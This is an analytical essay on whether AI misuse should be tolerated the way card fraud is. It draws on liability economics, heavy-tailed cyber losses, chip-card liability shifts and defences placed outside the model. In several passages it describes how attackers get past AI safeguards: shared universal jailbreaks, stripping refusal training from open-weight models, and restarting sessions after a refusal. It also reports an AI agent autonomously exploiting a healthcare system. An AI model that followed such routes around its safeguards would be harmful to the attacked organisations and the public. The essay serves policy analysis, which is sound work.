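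Waiting for an attack can also be a sensible policy, but only if the defender can afford the loss from the first one. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Moore and Rainer Böhme in which a defender is unsure which weakness attackers will find cheapest to exploit. If the defender can make repairs over time, it may do best to protect little at first and then fix whatever the attackers use. Uncertainty alone can therefore explain low spending on security, even when the defender bears the whole loss.

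### Do companies already bear most of the cost?

Critics of the market-failure view doubt that the share of losses falling on others is as large as it looks. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, concludes that the alleged failures are much smaller than they appear and that naive regulation could do more harm than good. In *Is There a Market Failure in Cybersecurity?*, Dourado and Brito argue that private networks know their own systems better than outsiders do and should have the greatest incentive to protect them. A careless company may lose its reputation, and a large customer can insist on inspections and compensation before signing a contract.

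Dourado draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people affected by an externality can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. In the fraud example, a company that bears a quarter of the loss would need to be paid $2.5 million to make it worth spending $9 million instead of $4 million. The extra spending would save other people $7.5 million, so they could pay the company and still be better off. An externality may also make no difference to the decision. If the company could end all the fraud for $2 million, it would do so even if it bore only 4% of the loss.

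Some evidence supports this reply. Moore and Anderson cite two studies in which companies' share prices fell after breaches of confidential or personal information. Gonzalez and Trček, in *Proper incentives for proper IT security management*, argue that the costs European banks had pushed onto cash machine users eventually came back to the banks through fraud, bad publicity and expensive repairs. But this took a long time, and a manager may have left the job by then.

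Bargaining and reputation also work best between parties who deal with each other. A large business can negotiate with an AI provider over prompt injection. But when a stranger uses the provider's AI to turn a woman's photograph into an explicit picture, she has no contract with the provider, and she couldn't have bargained beforehand because she didn't know she would be a victim. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger for harm to customers than for harm to outsiders.

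Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, think that the American government still has substantial preparatory work to do before it regulates to correct such failures. The most useful evidence would come from changes in who pays for the losses. In the fraud example, a company that already bore 80% of the loss would hardly react if the law made it bear all of it, and the total loss would fall only from $11.2 million to $10 million. If the company had borne only 4%, the total would fall from $50 million to $10 million. Such a change would also help distinguish McKenzie's explanation from Anderson's, since a company that already bears the whole loss and limits its security measures to spare its customers would not react at all.

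Laws that require companies to disclose data breaches come close to such a test, because they make carelessness more expensive. Moore and Anderson cite a study which found that these laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1% in the American states that adopted them. This suggests that reputation had been a weaker incentive than it could have been, but the effect is small, and some of it may have come from people protecting themselves after receiving a notice. For AI, researchers could check whether providers with weak safeguards lose customers after a public failure, and whether they lose as many when the victims are strangers as when the victims are customers.

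## The view that AI misuse could do harm too great to tolerate

McKenzie and Anderson explain tolerated losses differently, but both mostly have in mind losses frequent enough to count. A bank that refunds thousands of fraudulent $17 charges knows what they cost last year and can set money aside for next year's. If its checks were too lax, it can tighten them.

People who think AI misuse is different worry about an attack with a biological weapon, or one that shuts down a country's power grid. Such an attack may never happen, but it could kill a great many people at once, and the loss could not be refunded like a fraudulent card payment. A society therefore can't learn by trial and error how many of these attacks to tolerate, as a shop can with fraud.

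The argument applies only to misuse that helps someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write scam emails causes losses much more like those from card fraud.

### Why a calm record proves little

A loss distribution is *heavy-tailed* when a few rare events account for much of the total loss. Wealth follows a similar pattern, since adding the richest person alive to a crowd of a thousand would enormously increase the crowd's average wealth, while adding the tallest would hardly change its average height.

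Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found such a pattern in thefts of personal data. The chance that a breach exposes at least *V* people's identities is proportional to 1/*V*^0.7. A breach ten times as large is thus only about five times as rare, and breaches in each tenfold size range add about twice as much to the total loss as those in the range below. Because the exponent is below 1, the average loss never stabilizes, since a breach large enough to raise it again eventually occurs. When the period doubles, the total loss grows to about 2.7 times as much.

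Studies of financial losses have similar findings. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, a 2021 analysis of losses from 2008 to 2020 in the Advisen database, also estimated a tail so heavy that the average is not finite. In its 110 cases of cyber extortion, the mean loss was dozens of times the median. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that most direct losses from cyberattacks are small, around $0.5 million. But its *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability* (2024) put extreme losses at $2.5 billion, more than four times their size in 2017. The largest loss to expect in most years was only $141 million, according to Mexico Business News' *The IMF Warns of A Systemic Shock to the Financial Sector*. A manager could therefore go many years without seeing a loss close to the extreme.

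If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one. Twenty years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 14%. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above about 53% at the same confidence level. The evidence about today's models is even weaker, because the models of the first few years were far less capable.

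### A firm cannot pay more than it has

Companies that neglect losses falling on others can be made to pay for them, but Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* why this remedy fails for very large losses. An injurer is *judgment-proof* if he cannot pay for all the harm he causes. Someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of damage will treat it as a risk of losing $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage.

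Suppose misuse of one company's AI model has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. It therefore expects to pay at most $50 million a year, or 5% of the expected harm.

Suppose, as in the fraud example, that spending *z* million dollars a year on safeguards divides the risk by 1 + *z*. A company able to pay the whole trillion would spend about $31 million a year and cut the expected harm to $32 million. The company worth $50 billion would spend only $6 million a year, leaving an expected harm of $141 million.

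Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes an injurer pay only if he took less than proper care. Proper care in the example costs $31 million a year. A careless company worth $50 billion would spend $6 million on care and expect to pay another $7 million in damages, so it would remain careless. But a company worth more than $250 billion would take proper care, because that would cost less than being careless and risking damages. Under strict liability, which applies however careful the company was, it would take proper care only if it were worth the full $1 trillion.

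Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would otherwise never bear. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) therefore examines rules that would require injurers to hold enough assets or insurance.

Investors value the largest AI companies at far more than $50 billion, which makes the 5% figure too low for them. However, much of that value is expected future profit, which might disappear after a catastrophe, just when victims sought compensation. The calculation also leaves out conscience, criminal law and the fear of being shut down. Anthropic's strict biology classifiers are hard to explain by expected damages alone. The calculation does show that liability gives a company much too weak a reason to prevent the worst outcomes, so the public depends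 on the company's other motives.

### One failure can help many attackers

A universal jailbreak works for everyone who has it, whereas a thief with a stolen card number can use only one account, and only until the bank cancels the card.

Suppose 1,000 people each year try to get a model's help with a weapon, and each has a separate 1% chance of getting past its safeguards. About ten will succeed every year, and the developer has a fair chance of noticing. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance that somebody finds a universal jailbreak and shares it with the rest. The average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 succeed in one year out of 100 and nobody succeeds in the others. Engineers call this *correlated failure*. It makes extreme outcomes more likely, and it means that years without a success are weaker evidence that the risk is low.

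Developers can block a shared jailbreak once they learn of it, so the damage depends partly on how quickly they notice. They may also be slow to notice their own mistakes. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors would not have needed a jailbreak to get past those classifiers during that time.

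Attackers can also switch models, as in the example of the two competing providers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI expects someone refused by one model to try several others.

Cyberattacks have long caused correlated failures because many companies run the same software. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) lists the Marriott and Capital One breaches among the largest losses at single companies, and says they probably used up insurance of $350 million and $400 million. But it attributes the real tail risk to events that hit many companies at once. The IMF now fears that AI will make such events more likely by reducing the time and cost of finding weaknesses in widely used systems, according to The Tribune's *IMF warns AI-driven cyber threats could destabilize global financial markets*.

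### What current models can do

Safeguards matter more as models improve. If a developer halves the share of attacks that succeed, but each successful attack does three times as much harm, total harm still rises by 50%.

Cyber capability has grown fastest. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, called High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways to qualify as Critical:

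- The model can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI also found Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate has fallen even as the potential harm from each failure has grown. No published figures show which change is larger.

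AISI found that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. It also found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this narrow, by about April 2027 people will be able to download a model with Astra's hacking skills and remove its refusal training.

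Biology is harder to judge. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic was not certain that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the first threshold but treated it as if it had, and judged that it had not crossed the second. Anthropic called the catastrophic risk that remained with safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible".

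The evidence behind this judgment is mixed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. Biology experts who tried to plan an attack with the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time. One chemistry expert gave it 0. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of the yields and doses it gave were guesses. Users with enough expertise to challenge it tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward.

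The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is modestly better. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below the second threshold but wants Anthropic to say what score would put it above. He describes the procedure as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, written about the September model, MCNAIR asks for independent risk assessments.

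*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Mythos, which Anthropic offers to approved organizations, is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable. Much therefore depends on the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in June that an earlier version, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

### How much does AI add?

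Sceptics reply that a jailbreak matters only for its *capability gain*, which is what it lets an attacker do that other available tools would not. A textbook or a search engine may already supply most of the information in a dangerous answer, and growing a virus is much harder than reading about one.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial in which 153 participants tried tasks resembling steps in building a virus in a real laboratory. Access to AI did not significantly improve their success at the tasks, although participants with AI made modestly more progress on intermediate steps, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But the review also describes a study of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only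 the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI likewise found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

These results are compatible if AI helps much more with planning than with laboratory work. The danger from a novice working alone would then be smaller than the danger from a group that already has laboratory skills. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

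The answer also depends on what researchers compare a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. This is a sensible way to judge one release, though Reflection warns that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial involved no laboratory work. But if every developer uses the latest rival as its baseline, each release can look harmless while the total help attackers get, compared with having no AI, keeps growing.

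A small increase in risk can still matter when the potential harm is vast. If AI raised the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.12%, it would add $200 million a year in expected harm.

### Are the estimates speculative?

Nobody has measured a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar attack, and assuming 0.001% instead cuts the expected harm a hundredfold. The statistics on cyber losses don't settle the matter. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* had insurance claims from more than 150 smaller events but only four catastrophes between 2020 and 2024, and it says a proper test would need many more. An infinite average also cannot be literally true, because the number of people whose data can be stolen is finite. A curve fitted to data breaches contains no information about epidemics.

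The case for strictness therefore has to rest on how an attack might happen, and on evidence about each step. Some of that evidence exists. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, though almost none of the cases in the report involved Anthropic's strongest models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. This evidence shows that the danger is more than hypothetical, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

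### Payment cards could collapse too

Card fraud also carries a small risk of catastrophe. In *The Efficiency and Integrity of Payment Card Systems*, Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2012) asked whether a huge data breach, or several close together, might frighten many Americans into abandoning their cards. The researchers, from the Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and Chicago, conducted 17 interviews in 2009 with card networks, banks, merchants and others in the industry. They judged mass abandonment of cards quite unlikely, but not impossible.

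A card is useful because many shops accept it, and shops accept it because many customers carry it. This helps a card system survive small shocks. After a large enough shock, though, the loss of customers would drive away shops, which would drive away more customers, and the losses might be hard to reverse. Cheney and colleagues still thought that eliminating payment fraud entirely was neither possible nor efficient. If the risk of a rare catastrophe does not justify zero tolerance of card fraud, sceptics can ask why it should justify zero tolerance of AI misuse.

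The example shows that the difference between fraud and AI misuse is less clear than comparing a $17 refund with an epidemic suggests. But people who gave up their cards could pay in other ways, at some cost and inconvenience, and the Federal Reserve could lend to banks in difficulty. The card networks would also lose business in a collapse, so they have a strong reason to prevent one, and five of them together set up a council to write security standards. An AI developer might also lose its business after a catastrophe, but that loss could be a very small part of the harm.

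## The view that the defence belongs outside the model

A criminal who gets an AI model to write a convincing email must still get it past a spam filter, fool the recipient and get the payment through a bank before stealing anything. Even then, the police may trace the money. Rescorla, who doubts that developers can stop skilled people from misusing models, would concentrate defences on these later steps.

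Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that the defence against misuse belongs outside the model in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay on their blog AI as Normal Technology. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

### Why context matters

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask her to open an attachment, just as colleagues' emails do every day. The harmful part is the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. A mail filter can do better, because it can inspect the attachment and check any links against a list of malicious sites.

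Suppose a criminal sends 100,000 phishing emails. Filters stop 98% of them, 1% of the remaining 2,000 recipients fall for the trick, and banks block half of the resulting payments. That leaves ten thefts. If the filters stopped 99%, there would be five. A safeguard that halved the number of emails the criminal could write would also reduce the thefts to five, but it would probably block many legitimate emails too.

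The argument also applies to biology. Someone planning an attack would mostly ask general questions about growing cells, and a model that refused all such questions would be useless to biologists. The hard parts come later, when the attacker has to obtain materials, keep the cultures alive and spread the result.

AI agents weaken the argument somewhat, because an agent that carries out a whole cyberattack has much more information than a chatbot writing one email, including whose computers it is attacking. But it may not be able to tell whether the owner agreed. Companies hire testers to break into their systems, a practice called red teaming, and the testers use the same commands as criminals. The model cannot work out from the commands who has permission, but the developer can find out by checking its customers.

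Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. With explicit pictures of adults, a model cannot detect whether the person consented, so a developer has to block all of them or accept some abuse. They consider blocking worthwhile because it burdens honest users much less than refusing to write emails would. In practice, they judge safeguards partly by the harm false positives do, much as McKenzie judges checks on shoppers.

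Narayanan and Kapoor also see an advantage in models that a company runs on its own computers. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack, has far more information than a filter that checks each request alone. Such monitoring takes place outside the model but is still the developer's job. GovAI's 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* separates changes to the model, such as filtering its training data, from monitoring and access limits. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects any blanket rule about where safety measures belong. Both sides accept some measures in each place, so their practical disagreement is mostly about where further effort would prevent the most harm.

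### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan define *resilience* as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) made resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk. They defended it again in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. That essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify government limits on what companies release.

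They compare such limits to the control of nuclear weapons, which was enormously costly but partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, since the core techniques are well known. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the policy, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for it.

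Kapoor and Narayanan cite the early internet as a precedent. Worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage. The remedy was better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, bug bounties and faster patching, with no restriction on who could own a computer. Anyone could download tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders made good use of them. They admit that the change was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the harm.

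For AI, they want security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses that cannot currently defend themselves. In biology, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, records of who has access to dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Others treat resilience as a supplement to safeguards. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents it as a backup plan for when safeguards fail or someone gets around them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. He would judge a country's success with AI by the benefits left after accidents, misuse and disruption. A country could follow this advice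 and still have a tolerated-loss regime, though with smaller losses.

### Anyone can download a model

Safeguards on a hosted model restrain only people who cannot do the same thing with a downloadable, open-weight one. If an open-weight model is just as good for a given attack, jailbreaking the hosted model gives the attacker no added capability. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that attackers have reason to prefer the open model, because they can remove its refusal training and train it further for hacking, and no company is watching them.

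On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported, after an investigation, that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy. Businesses chose them because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as capable as the best models. The report's main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, 2026). Airbnb uses the Chinese models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of them. Neither company pays the developers, so spending is a poor measure of how much the models are used.

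Large companies that could pay for closed models often choose open ones instead, so a criminal who does the same may give up little, though a model that is good at customer service may be poor at hacking. The committees, which were worried about dependence on China, found much of the use hard to track even though the three companies briefed them, and criminals' copies would be even harder to track.

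### What Britain's cyber agency found

On November 24 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers combining red-teaming software, which directs an AI model through each stage of an attack, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. They attacked every system a victim had exposed to the internet, in quick succession. Some victims suffered outages, and others had their systems broken into.

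None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the AI tools did only what a typical attacker could already do. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person, but also easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier version.

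Johnson also reports a case that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described at a hacker conference in Virginia. An attacker told a model to find a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina, with hardly any further instructions. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a familiar mistake that lets outsiders send commands to a database. Loui said that many attackers use older models with weak safeguards and start a new session if the model refuses.

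This is good evidence for defending the target. Ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the attackers who were using old open models, and better safeguards on the leading models would not have stopped them. However, the resale of access to hosted models suggests that some attackers still find those models worth paying for.

The finding also describes one autumn's attacks. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the exercise had no planted flaw. The NCSC told organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, and last year's good practice may not be enough next year.

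### Who will do the work?

If victims could have prevented nearly all of these attacks, known remedies were going unused, which is one of the tests for a tolerated-loss regime. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin (2026) quotes a similar diagnosis from the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who spoke of vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap". An organization saves money by running outdated software, while the people whose data it holds may suffer much of the damage. Anderson's argument about incentives therefore applies to the targets of misuse as well as to AI developers, and there are far more targets than developers to persuade.

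Governments have incentives to restrict AI companies rather than build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can impose restrictions. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find morally satisfying. These incentives explain why governments have neglected resilience, but they are also a reason to doubt that governments will build it in time.

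Defenders are slow even when they are willing to act. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that attackers can automate more easily because they know at once whether an attack has worked. Defenders often cannot tell whether a change has made them safer, and they have to change systems that people are using. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives Chismon's example of a patch that disconnects a company's remote workers, so a person has to approve each step. Johnson reports that hurried patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some recent outages in the United States.

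Saxe is more optimistic, arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. This is probably right about a large software company. It is much less true of the airport in Ellis (2026), *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, which still has a Windows XP machine because nobody has updated a program that depends on something that dates from 2007 or earlier.

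So many severe flaws were found in October 2026 that some experts called the month "Black October". *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes growing fears that hackers using AI could take out large parts of the internet. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", since more people were repairing things. Both descriptions fit a month in which defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them. The number of flaws still open a year later would be better evidence of which is right.

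In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and they now think it plausible that attackers will gain the advantage.

### Harms with no later defence

When someone turns a woman's photograph into an explicit picture, no filter or bank can stop the picture before it does harm. A social network can delete it, but often only after others have seen it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that open models add substantially to this risk, so defences are weak both inside and outside the model.

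Screening DNA orders is a barrier to a biological attack, but its value depends on how many suppliers do it. A buyer refused by one company can try another, like the attackers who switch between two AI providers. Once an epidemic has begun, a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

Defences outside the model also place a burden on other people. Because anyone can now fake a realistic video, everyone has to learn new ways to judge what is real. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of this burden, but know of no legal way to make them. Without one, moving the defence outside the model may increase the share of the loss that falls on people other than the developer.

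### What is a few months' delay worth?

Those who favor strong safeguards reply that safeguards give defenders time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that modest restrictions could do this, but they estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months". AISI's comparison, which found a lag of four to seven months for two recent open-weight models, supports their estimate.

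How much this helps depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a new hosted model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, but its safeguards stop attackers from using it to do so, and they must wait *L* months for an equally capable open-weight model. Defenders start at once and repair a fixed share *r* of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. When the open-weight model appears, the share still vulnerable is (1 − *r*)^*L*. If the harm each month is proportional to the number of vulnerable systems, this is also the share of the total harm that the safeguards fail to prevent.

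| Repaired each month | Harm remaining with a 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 89% | 81% | 69% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 28% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 1% |

A short lag therefore helps a great deal with software that updates itself and hardly at all with old hospital equipment. If nobody repairs anything, the lag only delays the harm. Safeguards that also hinder defenders reduce the benefit of the lag. With a seven-month lag, slowing repairs from 10% to 5% a month until the open model arrives would raise the remaining harm from 48% to 70%. This is a good argument for giving approved defenders early access to the strongest models.

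When the danger is a rare catastrophe, delay has some value even if nobody uses the time to make repairs. In the earlier example of a 0.1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss, keeping the capability from attackers for six months would avoid about $500 million in expected harm. Developers could gain such a delay with each new generation of models, though it would get shorter if the lag keeps shrinking. The lag may be longer in biology than in hacking if the makers of open-weight models keep dangerous material out of their training data, but nothing obliges every maker to do so.

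## Does making the right party pay reduce card fraud?

A change in who pays for a loss can help distinguish Anderson's explanation from McKenzie's, since only a company that had neglected other people's losses should react strongly to the change. Lawmakers and card networks have repeatedly changed the rules on who pays for payment fraud, and these *liability shifts* provide several such tests.

### Who pays for a disputed payment?

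Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $400 coat from an American online shop. The cardholder sees the charge and complains to the bank that issued her card. She owes nothing if it is a credit card. Debit cards fall under a different federal rule, under which she owes nothing if she reports the charge within 60 days of the bank sending her statement. After that, she may have to cover later losses that a prompt report would have prevented.

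The issuing bank refunds her and starts a chargeback. The card network takes the $400 from the merchant's bank, which handles the shop's card payments, and that bank takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback, for example by showing that it has sent goods to the same customer at the same address before. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides. The merchant's bank loses money only if the shop cannot pay, usually because it has gone out of business.

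The law protects the cardholder, but the networks' own rules divide the rest of the loss. In the United States they generally work like this:

| Type of fraud | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Online, with a stolen card number | Merchant |
| Online, after the issuing bank has verified the buyer | Issuing bank |
| In a shop without a chip reader, with a copied chip card | Merchant or merchant's bank |
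| In a shop with a chip reader, with a copied card | Issuing bank |

An online shop can pass the risk of fraud losses to the issuing bank by asking it to verify the buyer, perhaps with a code sent to her phone. Many American shops don't, because they fear losing sales.

### How much fraud is there?

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). That was 6.43 cents per $100 of card volume, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The United States had 26% of the volume but 42% of the losses. This works out at about $14 billion, or 10.2 cents per $100, twice the rate in the rest of the world.

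European rates are lower. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank put losses on cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, at €1.329 billion in 2024. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* gives an earlier rate of 3.1 cents per €100. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses on British cards at £594.9 million in 2025.

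| Cards | Year | Loss | Loss per 100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2024 | $33.4 billion | 6.4 cents |
| United States | 2024 | $14.0 billion | 10.2 cents |
| US debit cards from large banks | 2023 | – | 17.6 cents |
| EEA | 2024 (rate: early 2023) | €1.3 billion | 3.1 cents |
| United Kingdom | 2025 | £0.6 billion | 5.7 pence |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Nilson counts losses to banks, merchants and payment processors, while the American debit figure also includes losses to cardholders. The European trend is also unclear. The EBA reported that card losses rose by 29% in 2024, but A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* says the value of fraudulent card payments rose by 4%. Some of the 29% increase may reflect how firms recorded their losses.

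The debit figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, which also describes who bore the losses. Multiplying each party's share by the total rate gives its loss per $100 of spending:

| Who bore the loss | Share in 2011 | Cents per $100 | Share in 2023 | Cents per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing banks | 59.8% | 4.7 | 28.3% | 5.0 |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 3.0 | 49.9% | 8.8 |
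| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 0.1 | 21.8% | 3.8 |
| Total | | 7.8 | | 17.6 |

Fraud more than doubled, but the issuing banks' losses hardly changed. The share of losses borne by others rose from 40% to 72%. Much of the increase in merchants' losses came from the growth of online shopping, where merchants bear about two-thirds of fraud losses.

The increase in cardholders' share of losses is harder to explain, because the law protects people well if they complain in time. Part of it comes from prepaid cards, whose holders bore 56% of fraud losses, but cardholders' share rose for every kind of card and fraud. Users also bore more than half of card fraud losses in several European countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). The usual description of card fraud as a cost shared between banks and shops is therefore out of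 date, because cardholders bear some of it too.

Merchants also help cover the banks' share of fraud losses through fees. On a regulated debit payment, an American bank can collect 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. The Federal Reserve (2023) explains that it based the percentage on banks' fraud losses, and it comes to 5 cents per $100, about what the average bank loses to fraud. The bank still has a reason to prevent fraud, because it collects the same fee if its losses fall.

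### Cash machines

In 1980 Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer in New York, disputed two cash machine withdrawals totaling $800. The bank's records indicated that someone had used her card and code, but her employer confirmed that she had been at work, and the court believed her. Federal rules likewise require the bank to prove that a customer authorized a disputed withdrawal.

British banks at the time could insist that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. After John Munden, a police officer, complained about withdrawals he had not made, a court convicted him of attempted fraud. An appeal court cleared him in 1996, after his building society refused to let the defense expert examine its computer system.

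Anderson compared Britain and the United States. American banks suffered less fraud and spent less on security, but they used the money more effectively. He suggested that British bank staff had become careless because they could dismiss complaints.

The countries also differed in other ways, including their banks, courts and criminals, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from liability. But a British bank that wrongly blamed a customer would not have recorded the withdrawal as fraud. British fraud was therefore probably even higher than it looked, which would strengthen Anderson's conclusion.

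### Why did America adopt chips so late?

A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto another card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code won't work for the next one. French banks had switched to chips by the early 1990s, and most British shops had by 2006. The American card networks did not shift liability until October 2015. Since then, the merchant's side has borne the loss when a thief uses a copy of a chip card in a shop without a chip reader.

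America was slow to adopt chip cards partly because its shops could cheaply check every payment with the issuing bank by telephone line, so the bank could block a card as soon as it noticed a problem. Calls cost more in much of Europe, where chips made it safer to accept payments without checking with the bank. America also had thousands of banks and millions of merchants to convert, and chip cards were of little use until shops had readers. Merchants would have had to buy those readers, but their incentive to do so was weak because banks bore most of the losses from copied cards.

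The delay therefore fits both theories. McKenzie could argue that chips were worth less in a country that already checked payments by telephone, and Anderson could argue that merchants had no reason to buy equipment that mainly saved the banks money. The liability shift was meant to give merchants a reason.

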